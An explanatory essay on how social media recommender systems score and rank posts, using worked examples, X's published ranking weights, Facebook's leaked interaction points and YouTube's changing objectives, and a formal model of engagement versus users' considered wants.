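# How Recommender Systems Trade Off Values, and What This Does to Public Information and Political Choice

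## What a recommender system optimises, and which values are at stake

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or news stories, for each user. Social networks, streaming services, online shops and news sites all use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system usually has no query to narrow the results, so its operator has much more freedom over what to show. A large platform has billions of items and only a few places on a screen, which the system fills by scoring items and putting the highest-scoring ones first. The system's objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximise. On most social media platforms, the core of the objective is predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time.

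The earliest recommender systems asked people for their opinions. GroupLens, which filtered Usenet discussion forums in the mid-1990s, collected ratings that readers gave with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. But *Beyond Engagement*, the Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, reports that it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched. Designers turned to data on what users were already doing. Social media platforms adopted ranking late, mostly in the 2010s; Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), platforms then applied the same optimisation to every kind of speech, so one objective ordered dance videos, health advice and election news alike.

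### How a platform assembles a feed

Most large recommender systems share a design. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, drawing on public documents and their own work at several platforms. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows the remaining pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. X, formerly Twitter, gathers about 1,700 (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*), some from accounts the user follows and the rest from other accounts.

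Next, a machine-learning model predicts what this user would do with each candidate. X's (2026) documentation for its For You feed lists fifteen predicted actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The model works mainly from past behaviour, in effect estimating how people with a similar record responded to similar posts.

The system then combines the predictions into one score per item and sorts the items by score. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe; X runs filters both before and after ranking. Many platforms add a re-ranking pass that compares the top items with each other, because ten posts that each score well may all come from the same author or cover the same scandal. The platform then shows the remaining items, with advertisements mixed in.

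### The score

For a user u and an item i, the usual formula is

S(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

or, for short, S = Σ wₖpₖ. Here n is the number of kinds of action that the system predicts, and k stands for any one of them: liking might be action 1 and replying action 2. The term pₖ(u, i) is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that user u takes action k if item i appears on the screen. The weight wₖ is the number by which the system multiplies that prediction, and S(u, i) is the resulting score. Weights can be negative. X, for instance, subtracts for a predicted block, mute or report. Some platforms put an expected amount, such as minutes of viewing, in place of a probability.

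Suppose a man spends most evenings replying angrily to political posts that he later wishes he had not seen. A recommender system is ranking two posts for him, using invented numbers. One is a friend's photograph of her garden, which the system predicts he will like with probability 0.10 and reply to with probability 0.01. The other is a jibe from a commentator he cannot stand, with a predicted probability of 0 for a like, 0.06 for a reply and 0.001 for a report. If a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50, the photograph scores 0.20 and the jibe 0.55, so the jibe goes first. If only the reply weight changes, from 10 to 1, the scores become 0.11 and 0.01 and the photograph goes first. The order switches at a reply weight of 3.

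Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw the line in the same place. The predictions are forecasts, which can be more or less accurate. The weights are "a judgment made by the platform". Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order alone, so only the ratios count, and a set of weights is really a table of exchange rates. In the example one reply buys ten likes. (X's published rates have also put a reply well above a like.)

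Engineers can add a term to the score for anything they can express as a number, such as the credibility of a source, the toxicity of the wording, or a prediction of how the user would answer a survey question about the post. Instead of adding up terms, some systems train a neural network to produce the score directly. Staff still assign a value to each kind of past behaviour to create the network's training labels. The relative weights of those behaviours are then contained in the labels, where outsiders will find them harder to read than in an explicit sum.

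### Whose values, and which

Stray and colleagues use "value" to mean something that a person or group considers important in life. They combined four earlier compilations with the results of a workshop of about 40 people from industry, universities and civil society to produce a list of 32 values under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values such as tradition and environmental sustainability. Because almost all the participants worked in the United States, the team added sources from other traditions. It does not present the list as universal.

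Five interests that are on that list or underlie it matter most for political information. The first is the user's momentary interest in being amused, provoked or kept company, which engagement tracks fairly well. The second is the user's considered judgement about what is worth his time. *Better Feeds*, an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), calls something close to this "long-term user value" and ties it to people's deliberate, forward-looking aspirations.

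The platform's revenue is also at stake. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer and do more, and the extra activity also provides data for targeting advertisements. But revenue is less closely tied to engagement than critics sometimes assume. Stray and colleagues point out that a subscription service mainly needs people not to cancel, and that even advertising-funded platforms often use separate systems with separate objectives to choose posts and advertisements.

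Creators want a fair share of exposure, but people disagree about what counts as fair. It could mean that work of equal quality gets equal attention, or that little-known musicians get a large enough audience to make staying on the service worthwhile. Finally, public goods are at stake, such as accurate information, a range of viewpoints and civil disagreement. These also matter for people who never open the app.

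No single ordering serves all five, because only one item can be at the top of a feed. Putting the jibe first better serves the man's interest of the moment and probably revenue, while putting the garden first better serves his considered judgement and civility. Public goods also conflict with each other, as when an accurate but insulting post competes with a polite falsehood. Stray and colleagues give harder cases, such as whether a system should withhold dieting videos from a user who asks for them, if it can infer that she has an eating disorder and research links such videos to bad outcomes for people like her. Her control over her feed conflicts with protecting her health, and the inference itself intrudes on her privacy.

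*Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) combines two objectives, a post's original ranking score and its credibility, in a weighted sum. Engineers can discard any ordering of posts if another does better on one objective and no worse on the other. Among the orderings that remain, any gain in credibility lowers the original score. Choosing between them depends on how much credibility is worth, which no calculation can settle. Stray and colleagues offer no procedure for settling it and list it as an open problem. They report that, in practice, teams inside a company negotiate over whether a gain on one measure justifies a loss on another.

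Public goods are at a disadvantage in that negotiation because platforms judge most changes by an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. Narayanan observes that such a test relies on each user's behaviour being independent of everyone else's. If a new ranking makes public debate coarser, it affects users in both groups, so comparing them may show no difference.

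A chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first, is the usual baseline in research on feeds. It gives users a rule they can understand and sources they chose themselves, but it also favours some posts over others. An account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as many places as one that posts a single careful piece, which is why Moehring and colleagues warn that the format rewards spam-like behaviour. The format also favours recent posts, so someone who checks the app at breakfast mostly misses what friends wrote the previous afternoon. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. Narayanan concludes that newest-first is an algorithm like any other and that no neutral design exists. So when researchers find that a ranked feed "amplifies" some kind of post relative to a chronological one,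 they are comparing two feeds that each favour certain posts.

### Four meanings of "what users want"

A common defence of recommender systems is that they give people what they want. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) disputes this defence, which it presents as an argument about welfare in which the system estimates users' preferences, recommends accordingly, and does good to the extent that it satisfies them. This aim, called preference satisfaction, can mean several things. The man who argues every night has at least three preferences that a platform might satisfy, and his recorded behaviour differs from all of them.

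A user's engagement is a record of their behaviour on the platform, such as how many replies they write and how many minutes they spend there. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to someone, possibly the platform itself. The record alone does not establish what the user wants.

His revealed preference is what his behaviour suggests he wants. The idea comes from economists, who infer people's tastes from what they buy. A platform that applies it here treats his replies as evidence that he wants more jibes.

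His stated preference is what he says when asked. If he is shown the jibe and asked "Would you like to see more like this?", he says no. He could also say so unprompted by pressing a "not interested" button, though operators at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control.

His considered preference is what he would want the app to do for him over the coming months if he thought about it calmly. This can also differ from his stated preference. During a quarrel, he may say that he never wants to hear from the other party again, but later, when he is calm, he may decide that he wants to know what its supporters think, as long as he hears it from people who argue in good faith.

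Platforms rely on behaviour partly because it gives them far more data than surveys do. Every post a user scrolls past yields a data point, while survey answers come from a small fraction of users about a small fraction of posts, and companies have to train models to predict the rest. But the same act can come from quite different states of mind. Moehring and colleagues sort signals by how deliberate, effortful, explicit and unambiguous they are, and recommend relying on the deliberate and explicit ones. Long comments rank high on deliberation and effort, but Moehring and colleagues acknowledge in a note that people also write them when "impulsively ranting", as the man did. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani argue in *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) that someone's choices alone cannot show what they want or what is best for them.

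### What might change in politics, and how to read the size of a change

Public debate about feeds tends to use the word "polarisation" for several different possible effects. The most direct effect is on exposure, meaning what appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads or believes it. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) separates what news readers say they prefer, what the system shows them and what they consume. Ideological segregation is the degree to which people with different politics see different content. It describes exposure across a population and does not directly measure anyone's attitudes.

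Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly a person feels towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other. A shift in issue opinion is a change of view on a policy, such as a tax or a border rule. If the two camps move further apart on policy, researchers call this issue polarisation. Radicalisation is a separate process in which a small number of people break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence.

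Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The man's feed is full of his opponents' posts, so by the usual measures he is hardly segregated, yet his dislike of them may grow without any of his policy views changing. If the platform showed him posts from his own side instead, segregation would rise, but his dislike might weaken, grow or stay the same. If news coverage made both parties' supporters equally more favourable to a tax, opinion would shift without changing either kind of polarisation. The popular remedy of showing people more diverse news assumes that feeds now lack diversity and that seeing more diverse news makes people more tolerant. Stray and colleagues judge the evidence on both points to be mixed.

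Researchers commonly measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer. Respondents rate each party from 0 (very cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points. If a different feed lowers the average gap from 50 to 48, the effect is 2 points.

To compare outcomes measured on different scales, studies divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies across people. If gaps in the sample have an SD of 25 points, a change of 2 points is 0.08 SD. For a bell-shaped outcome, that shift would move a person from the middle of the original distribution to about the 53rd percentile. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect, though a small average shift across millions of people can still matter in a close contest. "Statistically significant" means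 only that chance alone would rarely produce a result so large. A result that is not significant may mean that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to detect it. The margin of error helps to tell which.

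## What platform documents and source code show about the trade-offs

Companies rarely publish the weights in their ranking scores. Most of what outsiders know about these weights comes from code X has released since 2023, internal Facebook documents a former employee leaked in 2021, and papers and blog posts by YouTube's engineers. X's record is the fullest because the company has published weights for its main feed twice, three years apart.

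### X's first release, in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, later renamed X, published much of its ranking code on GitHub. Elon Musk, who had bought the company five months earlier, said that anyone would now be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

The documentation included a list of weights. According to Social Media Today, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. The largest weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. A predicted reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a reply that drew in the author counted 150 times as much. A prediction that the user would watch at least half of a video had a weight of 0.005. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media tools, cites the same documentation for weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

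Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, welcomed the heavy penalty for negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. He also noticed that Twitter had already changed the list once since publishing it. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw no reason to doubt that the code was authentic but called it highly redacted and incomplete.

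Some of the trade-offs in that code did not depend on predicted behaviour. Bekavac and Mayer went through its history and found that the 2023 versions multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. For someone who followed both accounts, a subscriber's post with a score of 0.05 would have ranked above a non-subscriber's post with a score of 0.19. X was selling reach, and the multipliers fixed how much a subscription counted against everything else in the formula. By the 2025 version, the multipliers were gone or remained only in code that no longer ran. A checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, but the code does not show how much difference it makes.

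### The Grok-based ranker

A large update in September 2025 added Grok, the large language model made by Musk's company xAI, to label posts for problems such as spam, violence and low quality. The update contained 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of 0.0. X loads the real values when the system runs, so outsiders could see which kinds of behaviour X might reward but not which ones it did.

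In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. Its ranking model, Phoenix, is adapted from Grok and is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. X said it had removed all "hand-engineered" features from the system. The model now learns what makes a post relevant from what each user has liked, replied to and shared, instead of relying on traits specified by engineers.

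X had removed some human judgement from the predictions but not from the ranking as a whole, because the score still depended on weights, which X did not publish. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* concluded that the system's structure could now be traced but that how it valued content remained unclear. Musk called the algorithm "dumb" and promised an update every four weeks.

An update on 15 May 2026 added a small trained version of Phoenix (a file of about 3 gigabytes) so that outsiders could run the whole sequence from finding posts to ranking them. It also added code for classifying content and placing advertisements. X again published the formula without the values of the weights.

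X released more of its code on 13 August 2026. The release included the parameters for weighting different signals and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes X as saying it wants people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that some researchers, whom X did not name, had seen the code beforehand.

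Antipov's report for a Russian computer security site, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), lists the weights in detail. Social Media Today, relaying a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, gives the same figures for the main actions, with some rounding. The table compares these weights with the 2023 list and with a later reading by Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from around the end of November 2026. A dash means the source gives no comparable figure.

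| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | About end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 | – |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
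| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The 2023 list had a single weight for all negative feedback except reports. The last column relies on the work of one X user, Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model. If he is right, several of the August weights lasted less than four months.

### Predictions for one viewer, not counts of past actions

People soon misread the August figures, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. According to Antipov, it explains that the weights apply to one viewer's predicted probabilities, so a post's score does not rise by 0.5 for each like it has received. Past likes and reports affect the score only indirectly, by changing what the model predicts.

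X also explained that the negative weights are so large because the average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If it were exactly a thousand times lower, the report term for an average post would subtract 234 ÷ 1,000 = 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term adds, or a little under half as much. With a weight of −1, predicted reports would have almost no effect on the order of anyone's feed.

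So a weight of −234 partly reflects how rare reports are and partly how much X wants to avoid them, and the number alone doesn't show how much each contributes. The weight still determines how reports trade off against other actions. For a given viewer, a rise of 0.001 in the probability of a report cancels a rise of 0.468 in the probability of a like.

The same explanation applies to organised campaigns to bury a post by reporting it. According to X's comments in the code, a user's negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts for ranking only if the post had appeared in that user's home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, sensibly cautions that mass reports could still trigger moderation systems outside this formula.

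### What a reply is worth

Suppose two posts compete for one place in a woman's feed. Post A is a local reporter's summary of a school budget. Post B is a taunt aimed at the people who voted for the budget. The example below uses invented probabilities and the weights of August 2026, and leaves out all other actions.

| Predicted action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
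|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.04 | 0.2000 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 0.0003 | −0.0702 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0716** | | **0.1698** |

She is less than half as likely to like the taunt as the summary, and three times as likely to report it. The taunt still scores more than twice as high, because she is eight times as likely to reply to it.

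If the probability that she reports the taunt rises from 0.0003 to 0.0008, the taunt's score falls to 0.0528 and the budget summary ranks first. The order switches at a reporting probability of about 0.00072. With the original probabilities, the order would also switch if X cut the reply weight below about 2.2.

Dividing the report weight by the reply weight gives the number of extra expected replies a more provocative wording needs to offset each extra expected report. That number was about 27 in 2023 (369 ÷ 13.5) and is about 47 at the August weights (234 ÷ 5). By this measure, X has made it harder for provocation to raise a post's score. Under the 2023 weights, the taunt would have outscored the summary by 0.265 to 0.081 even at the higher report probability, leaving aside copied links, which were not on that list.

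Milder negative signals matter more in practice than reporting a post, because people use them more readily. A mute cancels about 12 expected replies and a "not interested" about 9. But both require a deliberate act. Someone who quarrels every evening without pressing either button gives the model little basis for predicting that he will, so the scores of the posts he sees depend almost entirely on the reply term.

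*A Like Is Worth 0.5* also reports a weight of 0.004 for each second that the model expects the viewer to spend on a post; Antipov and Social Media Today do not list that figure. Though much smaller than a weight of 5, it can affect the ranking because it multiplies seconds rather than a probability. If the model expects the woman to spend 30 seconds on the budget summary and 3 on the taunt, the summary gains 0.12 and the taunt 0.012, which is just enough to put the summary first. A long quarrel under the taunt could hold her attention and raise the taunt's score instead. The blogger warns that the real contribution of viewing time also depends on how the model scales its predictions.

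X may soon give even more weight to the time users spend on posts. In October 2026 Musk said that the company was working on better predictions of how long users view a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X had not explained how much these predictions would count relative to existing signals.

### Adjustments after the sum

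X adjusts each post's total score after adding it up, and most of these adjustments serve interests that predicted engagement leaves out. Antipov reports that posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. If the taunt came from such an account, its score would drop to 0.127, still well above the summary's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

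A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep progressively less, down to a minimum of 25%. For authors with fewer than 1,000 followers, X can lift a new post to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place so that it gets a first audience, a small concession to creators' interest in fair exposure. X also moves similar posts apart, giving up some predicted engagement for variety. The blogger found this setting at 0.65, on a scale where 1 would ignore variety. Other rules, such as a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, operate outside the score.

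In August 2026 Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, said that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that staff knew this. He was responding to a study of hostile content on X (404 Media: *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Bier said that in July X gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

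Bier's statement is unusually direct testimony from inside a platform that one term in a score determined how much provocation people saw. The size of the improvement is harder to accept because he gave no data. Even the size of the boost is unclear. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* interprets the code as raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one. With that boost, the budget summary's score would rise from 0.0716 to 0.1466, still below the taunt's.

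When X announced a change to favour mutual followers that July, Bier gave a different reason. According to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026), the system had lacked data about mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt like a "battleground". Bier also expected the change to help groups form around shared interests.

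X has kept adjusting its scoring since. Mick found that in November it began labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's score, but the public code doesn't include the last switch needed to make this happen. Mick also traced the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and then −55.72. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10% larger, which looks more like staff adjusting the weight and watching the results than calculating how much a user's displeasure should count.

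### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook went through a similar sequence earlier, and its leaked documents include the internal argument, which X's code does not show. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges among friends and family, over passive viewing of news and video. He presented the change as good for users' well-being and expected it to reduce the time people spent on the site.

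Engineers put that aim into practice by assigning points to each type of interaction. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal published the point values in September 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction, such as the heart or the angry face, was worth 5, and so was a reshare without added text. A substantial comment or message was worth 30. Multipliers raised or lowered the points according to how close the two people interacting were.

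The measure did not match the aim, because it counted a long, furious exchange under a news story as an interaction, just like a conversation about a friend's new baby. Facebook's own researchers wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshares.

Political parties in several European countries told Facebook much the same. According to an internal report from 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the change in ranking. A party has reason to blame a platform for a tone it chose itself, but these accounts are still useful evidence about incentives because campaign staff watch closely which posts do well.

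A month later, The Washington Post followed up with an analysis, described in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, that used internal documents and interviews to trace how Facebook had changed the weights on emojis, videos and subject matter. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Post that the angry reaction was worth five likes from 2017, and that Facebook cut it to four in 2018. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each.

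After the last cut, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were no less active on Facebook. Staff had debated the angry reaction for three years as a trade-off between engagement and the quality of information, but at that point there seems to have been little engagement to lose.

Another decision did involve a trade-off. Facebook had stopped boosting civic and health posts that it expected people to reshare widely, and in 2020 staff proposed extending this change to other subjects. The Journal quotes an internal account of a meeting at which Zuckerberg resisted, saying the company would not go ahead if the change materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that measure in the name of well-being, and it now took priority over other values.

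Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which in some countries had been growing long before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to detect and limit this. Both points are fair, but neither contradicts the reported weights or the internal findings.

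Facebook began showing less political content in 2021. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, said it would again rank political posts from accounts a user follows much like other posts. It described liking a post as an explicit signal of what people find meaningful and viewing one as an implicit signal. Both are forms of engagement, so Meta was again inferring what political content people want to see mainly from what they do.

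### YouTube's successive objectives

YouTube at first favoured videos that people clicked on. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and preview images, and viewers clicked, felt cheated and left. In 2012 the company moved to watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Cristos Goodrow, who ran its recommendation engineering, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20% and that YouTube accepted the loss because it thought viewers were better served. The YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin wrote in 2016 that ranking by clicks promotes videos that users do not finish, so they trained their model to predict expected watch time instead.

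Watch time is also an imperfect measure, since people can spend an hour on something and regret it. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Goodrow said that only videos with four or five stars counted towards what the company called "valued watchtime". Engineers trained a model on the answers to predict everyone else's ratings, and the score includes these predicted ratings alongside its other predictions.

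In 2019 Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google described a YouTube ranker that predicted several engagement behaviours, such as clicks and watch time, and several satisfaction behaviours, such as likes and ratings. The system combined these predictions into one score, using weights that engineers tuned by hand to do well on both kinds of measure. The paper does not give the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether a ten-minute video that satisfied viewers ranked above an hour-long one that held their attention but that they would later rate at two stars.

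As well as measuring viewers' satisfaction, YouTube began in 2019 to reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules without doing so. It used human evaluators' judgements to train the classifiers. Better measures of satisfaction would not have led to this decision, because a viewer can be thoroughly satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat. The decision puts accuracy above what some users would say they want.

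### Gaps in the published code

Outsiders can check X's code in a way that they cannot check Goodrow's account of YouTube, but only in part. Bekavac and Mayer (of the University of St. Gallen) developed a method for determining how much of the code can be checked. They traced each decision back from the finished feed through the code to whatever produced it, discarding any component that the running system never reached. They then graded the remaining components by how much of each was public, from those whose logic and settings were both released to those that appeared only as a name.

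They found 13 dead ends, where the code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. These included the ranking models, the instructions behind Grok's labels and the weight values used in production. For example, X's code could remove a post that Grok had marked as spam, but nothing in the release defined spam. Publishing Grok's instructions would not fully solve the problem, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run.

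Bekavac and Mayer audited the older repository, as updated in September 2025. They did not examine the rewritten system of January 2026 or the August release, so their list of 13 gaps does not show what is missing now. The August release supplied weights and filtering code for the newer system. According to Antipov, it also included the code X uses to train and run Phoenix, with synthetic data and reduced configurations. Outsiders can experiment with these to learn how the system works, but they cannot reproduce the predictions X makes from its own users' histories.

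In the older code, Grok could label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral, but it is hard to tell whether the label affected what users saw. According to a comment in the code, X used it only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step in the release that used it. But X could also have the system record how many posts of each leaning it had served to each viewer. The release does not show whether X turned this on or how it used any records.

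Published code can also include mechanisms that a platform no longer uses. X's 2025 release still contained unused parts of the 2023 system, including 36 references to settings that no longer existed. Someone who read those files without checking whether the system still ran them could have mistakenly reported an abandoned mechanism as current.

Researchers could ask for the missing settings and logs if they had legal access to internal data, which the EU's Digital Services Act can provide. Without that access, outsiders have to trust that the published code is the code that runs. The problem may also spread. On Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Zuckerberg said the company was merging large language models into the recommender systems of Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

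Even a complete and current set of weights would not be enough to determine what people see, because the effect of a weight also depends on how users behave, what the model learns from them, and what authors post once they notice what the ranking rewards. For example, a reply weight of 5 does little harm on a platform where people mostly reply to friends, but a good deal of harm where they mostly reply to opponents.

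## Formal models of engagement and what users want

Whether a feed is good for its reader depends on how closely the reader's behaviour follows what they want. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models of a single user. These models show what must be true for engagement to be a good guide to what someone wants, but they cannot show how often real feeds fail to give people what they want.

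### The price in a limit

A platform that cares about both viewing time and satisfaction can combine them in a weighted sum. It can instead raise viewing time while keeping satisfaction above a set minimum. This minimum also implies a rate of exchange between the two, even though it can look like a refusal to trade one for the other.

Suppose engineers can choose among three rankings, with these invented results:

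| | Minutes per day | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | 60 | 3.5 |
| Ranking 2 | 57 | 3.8 |
| Ranking 3 | 50 | 4.0 |

If the platform requires satisfaction of at least 3.8, it picks ranking 2. It would make the same choice if it scored each ranking as minutes + λ × satisfaction, with any λ between 10 and 35. Below 10, ranking 2's 0.3-point gain over ranking 1 does not make up for the 3 minutes lost. Above 35, ranking 3's further 0.2 points outweigh the loss of another 7 minutes. By setting this minimum, the platform implicitly values a point of satisfaction at between 10 and 35 minutes of viewing.

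With many rankings to choose from, the range usually narrows to a single number. If M(s) is the longest viewing time the platform can achieve while keeping satisfaction at or above a limit s, that number is λ = −dM/ds, the minutes lost per point of satisfaction when the limit rises slightly. Economists call this a shadow price. It can be zero. With a limit of 3.4, for example, the platform would pick ranking 1, and satisfaction would have no weight until it fell to 3.4.

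Zuckerberg set a limit of this kind in 2020, when he required that a ranking change not materially reduce meaningful social interactions. Under this limit, no gain in accuracy could justify more than a small loss on that measure.

Now suppose ranking 1 shows twice as many false health claims as ranking 2, but the platform does not count them. Its calculation stays the same. A value that nobody measures has no weight in the ranking, so the system will choose a ranking that adds one second of viewing, however much of that value is lost. Banning the worst content only partly solves this. As Stray and colleagues point out, a rule against false information does not help a news recommender choose among the remaining stories.

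### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A platform that measures engagement perfectly and aims only to make its users happy can still serve them badly if they do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

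In a simple model, a user goes on to another item with probability c after each one, so she sees 1/(1 − c) items per visit on average. Each item takes time she values at 0.4, because she could have spent it elsewhere. With feed A, c is 0.5 and each item is worth 0.9 to her, so she sees two items on average and the visit has a net value of 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0. With feed B, c is 0.9 and each item is worth 0.3, so she sees ten items on average and the visit has a net value of 10 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −1.0. A platform that maximises the number of items viewed picks feed B, which leaves her worse off than if she had never opened the app.

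In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, however, feed B would fail. They divide the user into an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever appears, and a reflective self, who knows roughly what a visit is worth and decides whether to open the app. She would expect a visit to feed B to be worth −1.0, so she would stay away. The platform would do better with a feed that is barely worth visiting. If feed B's items were worth 0.41 each, a visit would be worth 0.1, and she would keep coming back and view ten items per visit, compared with two on feed A.

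Their full model works as follows. Each item is worth v to the reflective self and costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. But she may not be able to leave, because with probability p an item hooks the impulsive self, who goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average she views 1/(1 − q) items while she still wants them and then another p/(1 − p) that only cost her time:

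items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, she does not visit and both quantities are zero. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Utility of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The platform sees only engagement, shown in the middle column. Rising engagement looks like a great success until the user deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest exactly when a visit is worth nothing to the user.

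Moreish content can also benefit the user. Suppose the posts that hook people are also better, so that v rises from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 0.5. A visit is then worth 5 instead of 4, even with the extra item she did not want. Removing all the moreish content would then make her worse off.

When the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it must be more moreish than the best feed, keep her interested for longer with items of lower value, or both. The second can happen even if she has perfect self-control. For example, suppose one set of videos explains a repair in two items worth 3 each, and another spreads the explanation over five items worth 1.5 each. With W = 1 again, the first set gives her a utility of 4 and the second gives her 2.5, but the platform prefers the second because it keeps her watching longer.

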